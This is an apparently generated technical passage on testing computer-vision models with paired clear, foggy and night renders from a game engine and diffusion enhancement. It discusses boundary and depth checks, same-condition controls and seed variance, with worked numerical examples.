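Suppose a model scores 0.80 on clear renders and 0.60 on foggy ones, a loss of 0.20. If enhancing the images raised both scores equally, the loss would stay the same. But if enhancement adds 0.05 in clear weather and 0.15 in fog, because the network draws in outlines that the fog had hidden, the loss falls to 0.10. The images may look more real, but the test would measure only half the effect of the engine's fog.

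For fog, a tester can avoid some of this by enhancing only the clear image and then adding fog with the engine's depth map, so that both versions contain the same enhanced car. The enhancer must keep boundaries in place, or the depth map will no longer fit. The method doesn't work for night, when the light on every surface has to change.

### Checks before using generated pairs

The engine's label map shows where each object's outline should be. For every outline pixel, a program can measure the distance to the nearest edge in the enhanced image. Fog and darkness hide some edges even when the images are aligned, so the tester should count only edges still visible in the plain render of the same condition. The tester should also report results separately for each class, because a sideways shift of 4 pixels lowers a 20-pixel-wide pedestrian's IoU with the original label to 0.67 but barely changes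 the IoU of a nearby bus.

Depth is harder to check because a generated image has no true depth map, so a network has to estimate one. *SolarRenderer* (2026), a method for generating images from engine data, warns that these estimates contain the network's own errors. The tester should therefore run the same network on the plain renders. If its depth estimates differ by 4% on average between the clear and foggy renders, but by 9% between the enhanced versions, the enhancer has probably changed something.

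An engine can also supply a reference image for judging a weather edit. The tester gives the generator a clear render, asks it to add fog and compares the result with the engine's foggy render of the same scene. *Taming Adversarial Domain Transfer with Structural Constraints for Image Enhancement* (2017) used pairs from GTA V to assess weather translation in this way. The comparison is less reliable when the engine's weather is unrealistic. The rain in the paper's modified version of the game was not convincing, so its rainy images came from another dataset, which had no pairs.

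Generators need the same control as simulators, in which the condition stays unchanged. The tester asks for a sunny version of a sunny image, or enhances a clear frame without changing the weather, and checks how much the vision model's output changes. Pasios's results are close to such a control. Enhancing images towards Cityscapes raised the mean IoU by 3.8 points, with no change of weather requested. If rain then changed the mean IoU of images enhanced this way by three points, its effect would be smaller than that of the enhancement.

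A diffusion model starts from random noise set by a seed, and changing the seed can give a car different windows or move the edge of a kerb. Using the same seed for both images of a pair helps but doesn't guarantee the same details, because the input images differ. The tester should generate each version with several seeds and compare the variation between seeds with the difference between conditions.

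Suppose fog lowers the score for one scene by 0.05 with the first seed, but this drop has a standard deviation of 0.06 across seeds. One seed then gives almost no information about the drop for that scene, while the average over nine seeds has a standard error of 0.02. Over 100 scenes with one independent seed each, the seeds contribute an error of only 0.006 to the average drop. More seeds don't remove a consistent error, though. If the generator brightens every pedestrian at night, the error will appear with every seed, and the tester will notice it only by comparing the images with true night renders.
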